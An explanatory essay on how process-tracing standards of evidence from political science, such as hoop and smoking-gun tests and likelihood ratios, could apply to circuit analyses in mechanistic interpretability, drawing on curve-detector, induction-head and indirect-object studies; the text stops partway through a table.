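# Standards of Evidence for Case Studies of Neural Network Internals: What Process Tracing Offers Circuit Analysis

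## What is a circuit analysis, and in what sense is it a case study?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from circuit analysis. A circuit is a set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. In a circuit analysis, researchers identify a circuit and work out what each of its parts does, usually for one behaviour in one network.

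Social scientists have been arguing from single cases for longer than circuit researchers have. They want to know why a particular war broke out or why one government changed course, and they cannot run the event again. Process tracing is a method for explaining an outcome in a single case by testing rival explanations against diagnostic evidence from within that case. Its literature contains explicit rules about how much a finding should count, how to eliminate rival explanations and how far a conclusion extends. Few publications compare process tracing with circuit analysis. Whether these rules would improve arguments about circuits depends on what a circuit analysis consists of and what it is a study of.

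### How a transformer language model works

Most circuit analyses of language models deal with transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers.

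Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mix of the information they hold. If "Mary" occurs early in a sentence, a head may put most of its weight on "Mary" when processing the last position, and so carry information about that name forward. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, and often retrieves facts.

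Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

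where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token and $h'_k$ is the sum after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) This additive form is what makes the architecture convenient to take apart. A researcher can remove or exchange one term of the sum and watch what happens, though components in later layers will read the altered sum and may change their own outputs in response.

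Finally, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

### The tools of circuit analysis

A network's activations are the internal values it computes on a given input. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that tracks a concept and causally affects how the model handles that concept. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in that space. Researchers moved to directions because single neurons proved hard to interpret. The same neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

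Researchers commonly use two tools to look for information in activations without disturbing the model. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Its training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients that keeps most of them at zero. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, which someone labels by looking at the texts that activate it.

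The remaining tools intervene on the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Activation patching copies a component's internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, to see how the output shifts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why one might prefer patching. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs the output if the component matters for any of these. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

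Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that one component now has its stored value from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

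If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component mattered for that answer. To say how much, researchers often use the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

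For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5 divided by 7, or one half. Repeating this for every head or layer shows which components matter, and the researcher uses these results to propose a circuit. The researcher can also check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task.

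### What makes a study a case study

In *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, the political scientist John Gerring (2004) complained that the term "case study" had become a "definitional morass". Some people used it for any qualitative work, some for fieldwork, and others for process tracing. He defined it more narrowly as "an intensive study of a single unit" carried out to understand a larger class of similar units. A unit might be a country, a revolution, a party or a person. Most writers would call the unit a case, as Gerring did in a 2007 version of the definition, which Levy quotes in *Case Studies*. That version requires only that the study aim "at least in part" to understand the larger class.

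This definition doesn't limit the amount of data. A study of the French Revolution that compares France before and after the event already has two observations, and it can add more by comparing provinces, towns or individuals. Gerring points out that a single national survey will have a larger sample than any conceivable comparison of countries. A case study lacks variation across units, and what counts as a unit depends on the claim. France is one unit in an argument about revolutions in general, but a population of many units in an argument about French voters.

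In Gerring's terms, the same work can also be both a study of one unit and a case study of a broader class. Graham Allison's 1971 book is a study of the Cuban missile crisis, which its subtitle names, and a case study of government decision-making, which its title, *Essence of Decision*, suggests. The evidence for these two kinds of claim is not equally strong. Gerring thinks some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, since readers want to know both what is particular to a case and what is general about it. He recommends saying which propositions describe the unit and which describe the class.

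### Four things that can be the case

Gerring does not discuss neural networks. When his definition is applied to them, at least four things could be the unit, and published work does not always make clear which.

| The case | What can vary inside it | What a study of one leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Components, features, token positions | Whether the model handles another prompt in the same way |
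| One behaviour of one model | Prompts that call for the behaviour | Inputs unlike those in the data set; other behaviours |
| One trained model | Behaviours and prompts | Other sizes, other training runs, earlier stages of training |
| One model family | Sizes, random seeds, stages of training | Other architectures and other training data |

Interpretability researchers themselves draw the line between the top two rows. Barez and colleagues separate query-level circuits, which explain the output for a particular prompt, from task-level circuits, which are meant to explain a capability. To find a task-level circuit, researchers use a data set of examples to represent the capability and average the scores of components over it. The data set therefore also determines how far the finding applies. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not show how a model behaves on prompts other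 than those used to produce them.

An experiment by Zhang and Nanda shows how much sample size can depend on whether we count prompts, behaviours or trained models. They studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". They patched the model's 144 attention heads one at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts, which comes to 72,000 patched runs for each way of corrupting the prompt. This is a respectable sample of prompts, but it covers only one behaviour and one trained model. Another thousand prompts would make the averages for GPT-2 Small more precise but provide no evidence about GPT-2 Medium.

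In *Position*, which argues for studying how training produces behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that most circuit analyses examine a single model and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one moment of training). When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they say, it is usually unknown whether the circuit exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different random seed. They add that comparing a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise, and a researcher who studies only one seed cannot tell that noise from the phenomenon.

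Researchers in both disciplines also seem to overgeneralize in much the same way, by describing a study of one unit as a study of its whole class. Gerring regrets that many studies of politics in the United States are presented as studies of politics in general. Biderman and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who study models trained mostly on English tend to describe their work as research on "language models".

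Sometimes, though, only one model is of interest. A company that needs to explain why its deployed assistant gave a certain answer is not generalizing to other assistants. By Gerring's definition its investigation is simply a study, and covering only one model is no defect. This is rarely true of a circuit analysis of GPT-2 Small, because few people care about GPT-2 Small for its own sake. They care about what the analysis suggests about larger models, which makes it a case study whether or not it is labeled as one.

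### Why work full of numbers counts as qualitative

This work can be called qualitative even though it produces tens of thousands of measurements. In *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, the political scientists Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006) distinguish data-set observations from causal-process observations, which helps explain why. A data-set observation is a row in a table, containing all the scores for one case in the same columns as every other case. A causal-process observation is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that lies outside any such table but still helps decide between explanations.

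They illustrate the difference with the history of childbed fever. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one for training doctors and the other for training midwives. Between 1839 and 1847, mothers in the doctors' clinic died at more than two and a half times the rate of mothers in the other. Those two death rates are data-set observations. They showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. Then a colleague of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis was pricked by a student's knife during an autopsy and died of the same illness that was killing the mothers. Medical students took part in autopsies and midwives did not, so Semmelweis inferred from this one death that the students were carrying matter from the corpses to the patients. In May 1847 he made them disinfect their hands, and mortality fell to the level of the midwives' clinic.

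The distinction has critics. Nathaniel Beck accepts that such observations may help explain a single event but denies that they support causal claims about general phenomena. Brady and colleagues report this objection and reject it. Beck (2017), in *Causal Process “Observation”*, returned to the question of whether the term is an oxymoron. Gerring holds that all empirical evidence of causation, including evidence from case studies, consists of causes and effects varying together. Patching fits that description fairly well, because the corrupted and patched runs differ in only one respect, which the researcher controls.

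Brady and colleagues do not discuss neural networks either, so what follows extends their distinction by analogy. A table of patching effects with one row per prompt is plainly a data set in their sense. Other findings in a circuit analysis work more like the autopsy. Zhang and Nanda report that certain heads in GPT-2 Small, known as name movers, place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object, the name that the model should output, across 500 prompts. This figure matters to the argument because it shows what the heads do, which is attend to the correct name just before the model produces it. A numerical finding can therefore be either kind of evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, makes a similar point about his own field, where a diagnostic piece of evidence is sometimes a count.

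A circuit analysis is qualitative as a whole because someone has to judge whether its pieces of evidence fit together. A patching effect, an attention weight and a probe's accuracy are measures of different things on different scales, and no agreed formula combines them into a verdict on the proposed circuit. Zhang and Nanda tried to remove some of the judgement by counting a head as detected only if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they used the logit difference as the measure, this rule found one of the three name movers. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires extensive manual inspection and a finer form of patching that alters one connection at a time.

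*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of deep learning theory by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human-judged evidence than on compact mathematical laws. They consider this natural, since functions that carry meaning are hard to characterise mathematically. They are contrasting the field with physics, while political scientists use "qualitative" to draw a slightly different contrast, but in both senses qualitative work depends on the researcher's judgement.

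Process tracing has rules for three of the decisions that this judgement involves. The first is how much weight to give a single finding. Process tracers grade findings with four tests, from one that barely shifts belief to one that settles the matter. The second is how to handle rival explanations, which are specific alternative accounts of the same findings. If patching a head has a large effect, for example, a rival explanation might be that the head only passes on a signal that another head computed. The third is how far to generalize from one case. For most circuits, this means deciding what to believe about models that nobody has yet examined.

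## How does process tracing judge a single piece of evidence?

Process tracers weigh a finding by asking how likely they would be to see it if the hypothesis were true, and how easily something else could have produced it. They use the answers to classify the finding under one of four tests, which political scientists named and refined between 1997 and 2012.

### From narrative to tests

Process tracing is older than the tests used to judge its evidence. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes and policies, reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Andrew Bennett and a co-author trace the term to cognitive psychology. They also quote a 2005 book by Bennett and Alexander George, who looked in histories, archives and interviews for signs of the causal process that a theory implies. The simplest version George and Bennett allowed, quoted in *George and Bennett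 on case study methodology* (2014), is a detailed story of how an event came about. A more demanding version turns the story into an explanation in explicit theoretical terms. Even a detailed and accurate story can leave readers unsure how much weight to give any one detail.

Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sets out four tests for judging a piece of evidence. In 2010 Bennett classified the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis, and a year later Collier adapted this scheme into a table that also covers rival hypotheses. Mahoney's *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) then examined what gives the tests their force. For Dowding, process tracing "seems to be defined by the four tests". The tests are also used outside political science. Punton and Welle's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and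 Smoking Guns* (2015) discusses process tracing as a way to assess development aid, with Oxfam's work on universal health care in Ghana as one example.

Researchers talk about the tests more than they use them. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, credits the methodologist Zaks with noticing that the studies held up as models of process tracing typically neither use the term nor apply the tests. Mahoney likewise thinks most researchers apply them only implicitly. So the rules largely reconstruct how careful people were already reasoning.

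### Certainty and uniqueness

Van Evera grades a test by how certain and how unique its prediction is. A certain prediction is "an unequivocal forecast" of something that must happen if the theory is right, so its failure counts heavily against the theory. A unique prediction is "a forecast not made by other known theories". Its success strongly supports the theory, because nothing else would plausibly have produced the result.

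A hoop test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. Learning that a murder suspect was in another state that day clears him, but learning that he was in the right state would prove little, since many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but many guilty people are never seen with one. Film from a bank's security camera is doubly decisive because it shows either the suspect or somebody else robbing the bank. Most predictions are neither very certain nor very unique, and checking them yields only weak evidence, called straws in the wind. For example, we would expect Hitler to have left a written order for the Holocaust. No such order exists, but historians still agree that he ordered it.

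The table gives each test's effects, with the gradations for rivals that Collier uses.

| Test | Certainty | Uniqueness | If the hypothesis passes | If the hypothesis fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | Low | Low | It gains a little; rivals lose slightly | It loses slightly; rivals gain slightly |
| Hoop | High | Low | It stays in contention, unconfirmed; rivals lose somewhat | It is out; rivals gain somewhat |
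| Smoking-gun | Low | High | It has strong support; rivals lose substantially | It loses somewhat; rivals gain somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | High | High | It has strong support; rivals are out | It is out; rivals gain substantially |

The scheme is least precise about how a test affects rival hypotheses. Failing either a hoop test or a doubly decisive test eliminates the hypothesis, yet rivals are said to gain somewhat from a failed hoop test and substantially from a failed doubly decisive test. If there is only one rival and one of the two hypotheses must be true, either failure should establish the rival.

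Historians often agree about a document but disagree about how certain or unique the prediction it bears on was. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II talked belligerently in a meeting with his military leaders. Some historians of the Fischer school, who believe that the German elite plotted to start a major war, treated this meeting as a smoking gun. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. If he would have talked that way even without a plot, the meeting is much weaker evidence of one.

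A dispute over the Spanish-American War of 1898 is about certainty instead. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the war and seize the Philippines. Others object that there is no mention of a conspiracy in the leaders' diaries and private letters or in the official archives. Defenders of the theory answer that good conspirators leave no records, which would make the lack of any mention only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Van Evera concludes that authors should state how certain and how unique their predictions are, and explain why.

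He also warns that a test can be too strong to be fair. If an opposing force masks a cause's effect, a valid theory will fail the test, and an investigator who mistakes it for an ordinary hoop test will reject a true explanation.

### The clues in "Silver Blaze"

Collier demonstrates the tests on a Sherlock Holmes story. The racehorse Silver Blaze, the favourite for a big race, disappears from its stable. Its trainer, John Straker, lies dead with his head shattered, and someone has drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Suspicion falls on Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable looking for inside information. Holmes concludes that Straker took the horse out at night to injure it so that it would lose, and that the frightened animal killed him with a kick.

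Two of the clues are straws in the wind. One is that Straker had a bill from an expensive women's clothing store in his pocket, and his wife knew nothing about the clothes. This suggests a mistress, money trouble and a motive for fixing the race, but people also have innocent reasons for carrying bills. The other is that the dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, so the visitor was probably someone it knew. Straker fits, but so would anyone else the dog knew.

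Simpson carried a potential murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test. If he had been unarmed, it would be hard to see how he could have shattered anyone's head. Having a weapon keeps him a suspect but doesn't show that he used it.

Simpson's timid manner is harder to grade because the result depends on what the investigator believes about timid men. On the strong assumption that a timid man could never strike such a savage blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is no longer a suspect. On the weaker and more believable assumption that timid men seldom commit savage murders but occasionally do, his manner is a straw in the wind, and he remains a suspect.

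The unusual surgical knife found with Straker raises the same problem. If hardly anyone would carry such a knife without meaning to use it, it is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that Straker planned to harm the horse. If carrying one is a little odd, its presence could be a coincidence, and it only makes the hypothesis more plausible.

The curried mutton would hide the taste of opium, and only someone in Straker's household could have put the dish on the menu. Collier treats it as a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the chain of events began in that household, and as a hoop test that Simpson fails, since Simpson had no say over dinner. A finding can strongly support one hypothesis when it is very improbable under another.

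Even the inference from the mutton depends on ruling out coincidence, because Simpson could in principle have arrived with opium on a night when the household happened to serve curry. Collier notes that Holmes misjudges a coincidence in "The Second Stain". Watson calls two events "an amazing coincidence", and Holmes insists that they must be connected, but they turn out to be only tangentially connected.

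No single clue in "Silver Blaze" provides a doubly decisive test, so Collier has to build one by eliminating the other suspects and combining the remaining clues. Bennett considers doubly decisive tests rare in social science.

### The tests as ratios

These judgements become easier to compare when they are written as probabilities. The likelihood of a finding under an explanation is the probability of that finding if the explanation is true. The likelihood ratio is how probable a finding is under one explanation, divided by how probable it is under a rival. For a finding $E$ and two explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$, Bayes' rule gives

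$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two explanations after the finding. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the finding does not distinguish between the explanations, however striking it looks.

Van Evera's two properties correspond roughly to the two likelihoods. A prediction is certain if its probability under the hypothesis, $p$, is close to 1, and unique if its probability under the rival, $q$, is close to 0. Passing the test multiplies the odds of the hypothesis against the rival by $p/q$, and failing multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

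| Test | Chance of passing if the hypothesis is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | Passing multiplies the odds by | Failing divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 20 |

Suppose the hypothesis and its rival start out equally probable and one of them must be true. Passing this hoop test raises the hypothesis from 50% to about 61%, while failing lowers it to about 11%. Passing the smoking-gun test raises it to about 95%, while failing lowers it only to about 45%.

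An 11% chance is well short of elimination. A failed hoop test eliminates a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made passing certain, and even small departures from certainty matter a great deal. If the chance of passing under the hypothesis were 0.99 instead of 0.95, failing would divide the odds by 40 instead of 8. An investigator who calls something a hoop test is therefore making a strong claim about how close that chance is to 1.

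The same method applies to Simpson's timid manner. Suppose half of innocent men in his position would seem that timid. The clue then divides the odds of his guilt by 50 if only one savage murderer in a hundred would seem that timid, but only by 2 if one in four would.

The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) use the example of a suspect's glove found at a crime scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove would be very surprising unless its owner were guilty. If the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, the glove is much less informative. The dog's silence in "Silver Blaze" likewise does little to distinguish between the people it knew, but it is stronger evidence against a stranger. To judge a likelihood, Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to "mentally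 inhabit the world" of each hypothesis and ask how surprising the evidence would be there.

### Where the grades come from

The numbers for timid murderers describe murderers in general. In *Teaching Process Tracing*, Collier lists some of the general knowledge Holmes relies on, such as how dogs behave, which receipts people carry in their pockets and what surgical knives are like. As Mahoney makes explicit, a test combines a fact from the case with a generalization the investigator already accepts, and the test can be no stronger than that generalization.

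One of Mahoney's examples comes from Theda Skocpol's work on social revolutions. She argues that peasants need some land and some autonomy to form strong rural communities. In Prussia east of the Elbe, peasants held at most tiny plots and landlords supervised them closely, so strong rural communities did not exist there. Her generalization is close to a platitude, which Mahoney regards as an advantage. It doesn't have to hold everywhere, as long as its scope conditions (the stated limits on where it applies) include the case. If it holds only usually, the test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. If it is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if the facts of the case are accurate.

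This may be harder for neural networks than for racehorses, because almost everyone knows how dogs treat strangers, but there is no comparable common knowledge about what an attention head usually does.

Mahoney also divides explanation into three tasks. The investigator must show that the supposed cause occurred, that the outcome occurred, and that the cause produced the outcome. The first two tasks are descriptive, and a researcher can complete both without explaining anything. Mahoney's main illustration is a study by the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen of the Indian state of Kerala, where women appeared to have unusually high status. Nobody can observe status directly, but high status should leave traces such as good female literacy and life expectancy. India as a whole lacked these traces and failed the hoop test, while Kerala passed.

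Passing this hoop test counted for more than usual because such figures were rare among Indian states and in very poor countries generally. Mahoney's rule is that a hoop test is harder to pass, and passing it counts for more, when the required condition is uncommon. In the illustrative hoop test, if the chance of passing under the rival hypothesis fell from 0.6 to 0.1, passing would multiply the odds by 9.5 instead of 1.6.

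He makes a similar point about smoking-gun tests. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed the hypothesis that people in Kerala consumed few calories, but Kerala had comparatively little of it. Failing a smoking-gun test normally weakens a hypothesis only slightly, but this failure weakened it a lot because severe undernutrition was common elsewhere in India and should have been easy to find in Kerala if the hypothesis were true.

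### Necessary evidence and necessary causes

Mahoney looks for a mechanism, an intermediate step between two things, to show that one produced the other. This part of his account uses "necessary" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Evidence is necessary for a hypothesis if the hypothesis cannot be true without it, while a cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hoop tests concern the first sense, and researchers can use them on hypotheses about any type of cause.

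One hypothesis about Kerala was that progressive public policy was sufficient by itself to produce women's high status. If so, it must also have been sufficient to produce every step that the outcome required. Drèze and Sen considered a long-standing high ratio of women to men one such step. This ratio had cultural roots, including partly matrilineal inheritance, and policy alone could not have produced it. The hypothesis that policy was sufficient therefore failed a hoop test.

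A second hypothesis was that the policy was necessary for women's high status. Mahoney reasons that high status required extensive female education, which in turn required the policy. If both links hold, the policy must have been necessary for high status. This is a smoking-gun test because the two links together are sufficient evidence that the policy was a necessary cause.

The logic is valid, but the first link looks weaker than the label suggests. In the passage Mahoney quotes, Drèze and Sen write only that it would be surprising if female education "had not contributed" to women's prospects. A factor can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. On that evidence, this is closer to a straw-in-the-wind test.

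Mahoney does not discuss neural networks, but one meaning can apply without the other in a circuit analysis too. Suppose a researcher claims that a particular attention head supplies the name in GPT-2 Small's answer. If ablating the head ruins the answer, the head is necessary for the behaviour under the conditions of that experiment. That does not make the result necessary for the researcher's claim to be true. If another head could take over, the answer might survive the ablation even though the claim was true, so the experiment would not be a hoop test. A ruined answer is not a smoking gun for the claim either, because ablating a head that merely passes the name along could also ruin the answer.

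### Whether the labels are worth keeping

Fairfield and Charman would drop the names of the four tests. They argue that support for a hypothesis is "always a matter of degree, not type", and that once a researcher has judged the likelihoods, a label adds nothing. They find much of Van Evera's reasoning intuitively Bayesian, but think named tests, which a hypothesis either passes or fails, still resemble procedures from frequentist statistics, the main alternative to the Bayesian approach.

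Fairfield and Charman discuss a smoking-gun test that Bennett illustrated with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4. They consider such evidence noticeable but too weak to deserve the name. The smoking gun in the table above has the same likelihood of 0.2 under the hypothesis, but a ratio of 20. Two researchers could therefore both report a smoking gun when one's likelihood ratio is five times the other's.

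The objection is strongest once the result is known, because only one ratio then matters and the test's label can obscure it. In the illustrative table, passing the hoop test multiplies the odds by 1.6 and passing the straw-in-the-wind test multiplies them by 1.5, a difference that hardly justifies separate labels.

The labels are more useful before the result is known, because they describe what would follow from either outcome. Calling something a hoop test means that failure would count seriously against the hypothesis, whereas failing a smoking-gun test would count little against it. Using the labels also helps researchers consider certainty and uniqueness separately, which is easy to forget when a finding looks impressive. Collier claims only that the categories are a "useful heuristic", and he allows for tests that fall between them.

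Fairfield and Charman also concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. A researcher who can't say whether a likelihood is 0.6 or 0.8 may still know that the finding had to appear if the hypothesis was true. "Hoop test" then fairly describes what the researcher knows, provided the researcher also gives the reasons for the label.

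## How do circuit papers argue for their claims?

Circuit researchers took their standards of evidence mostly from neuroscience and biology. Four well-known studies, published between 2020 and 2025, show how researchers apply these standards. One is about what a handful of neurons respond to, one about what causes a general ability, one about how a model performs a single task, and one about how a model answers individual prompts.

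### Seven arguments about ten neurons

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, claimed that one of its early layers contains neurons that detect curves. Nothing in the training asked for curve detectors, and many researchers doubted that neurons track anything so easy to name. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments:

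1. When researchers adjust an image step by step to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, they get a picture of a curve.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Drawings of curves excite it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
4. As researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation starts to fire.
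5. The weights leading into the neuron form a recognisable algorithm for detecting curves.
6. Neurons in later layers use its output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Researchers can set the weights of a new network by hand, following that algorithm, and obtain neurons that behave much like the originals.

The arguments protect against different mistakes. The optimised images show that curves cause the neuron to fire, but they reveal only the stimulus that excites it most, and it might respond weakly to many other things. Photographs show how it behaves on ordinary inputs, but things that occur together in photographs are hard to separate. Many of the images that most excited one neuron were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) traced the neuron's activation back to the previous layer and showed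 that it was responding to the curves in the images.

"Curve Detectors" splits the statement that a neuron "detects curves" into four claims. The first is that the neuron fires because of curves themselves rather than something that accompanies them. The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no important second function. The fourth is that the ten curve-detecting neurons in the study together cover every orientation.

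The third of these claims was the hardest to support. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. Nearly all the strongest activations came from curves, but the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that excited it weakly did not seem to contain a curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, partly because tracing the activations back revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Some of those curves may well be there, but the labels were supposed to be an independent check on the neuron, and correcting them with the neuron's own activity makes the test easier to pass.

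A test with angles better distinguished the hypothesis from a specific rival, that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers drew angles and gradually rounded off the corners. The neurons responded to the angles, but more strongly as the corners became rounder. This pattern is expected of a curve detector but unlikely in a neuron sensitive only to orientation.

A year later, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the neurons in the hand-built network approximated the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Another algorithm might also be sufficient, so the case that InceptionV1 uses this one still depends on how its weights are interpreted, and Olah and colleagues admit that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They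 also do not rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found that some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret help represent interpretable features.

### Induction heads and a table of grades

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the much broader claim that induction heads may be the source of most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means that language models predict words late in a text better than words near its start, because they have more context to draw on. The paper measures it by how much the loss, a score for prediction error, falls between the 50th and the 500th token.

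An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley", the head promotes "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. This requires information about which token preceded each position, which normally has to come from a head in an earlier layer. A standard transformer with one layer therefore cannot form induction heads.

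The study covered 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Unusually, its authors graded each of their six arguments by type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
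| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Some induction heads also perform abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The weights show how induction heads work | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
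| Measurements look alike in small and large models | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. Neither happened in one-layer models. The researchers think a coincidence across so many models is very improbable. But the models may have learned at that point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The timing would look the same either way, so it does little to show whether induction heads themselves caused the rise. The timing evidence is weaker still for the large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each during training, compared with 200 for the small ones.

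"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" adds to its evidence from timing by changing the architecture so that even a single layer could tell which token came before each position. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer models, as the hypothesis predicted. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, only part of the improvement should have come early, with the rest at the usual time. The paper concludes that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but allows that bigger models might have other mechanisms.

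Olsson and colleagues' best evidence came from ablation, which suggested that induction heads produce almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs. For two-layer models of this type, they also argued by elimination. The only other candidate they could see was a simpler kind of head that copies tokens, but one-layer models have those heads too and don't show the same increase in in-context learning.

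For its large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies on examples instead of ablations. The computation needed to ablate every head grows faster than the model. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also helped with translation, and another placed about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in a pattern-matching task. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for.

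The overall grade for the majority claim in large models is "medium, correlational", the same as for the best single argument, which is based on timing. The other arguments would not raise it much. For example, the resemblance between small and large models is inferred from the rest of the evidence, so it provides little independent support. Olsson and colleagues call their case circumstantial and say they published it partly to encourage people to report inconclusive evidence of this kind. Later studies examined how much induction heads matter in larger models.

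### Explaining one task from input to output

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) aimed to explain a whole behaviour, GPT-2 Small's performance on the indirect-object task. One of their example prompts ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should supply "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

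A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of head | Claimed role in the example | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Signals that "John" has occurred before | Attends from a repeated token to its first occurrence, even in random text |
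| Previous token | Copies information about "John" to the next position | Attends mainly to the preceding token |
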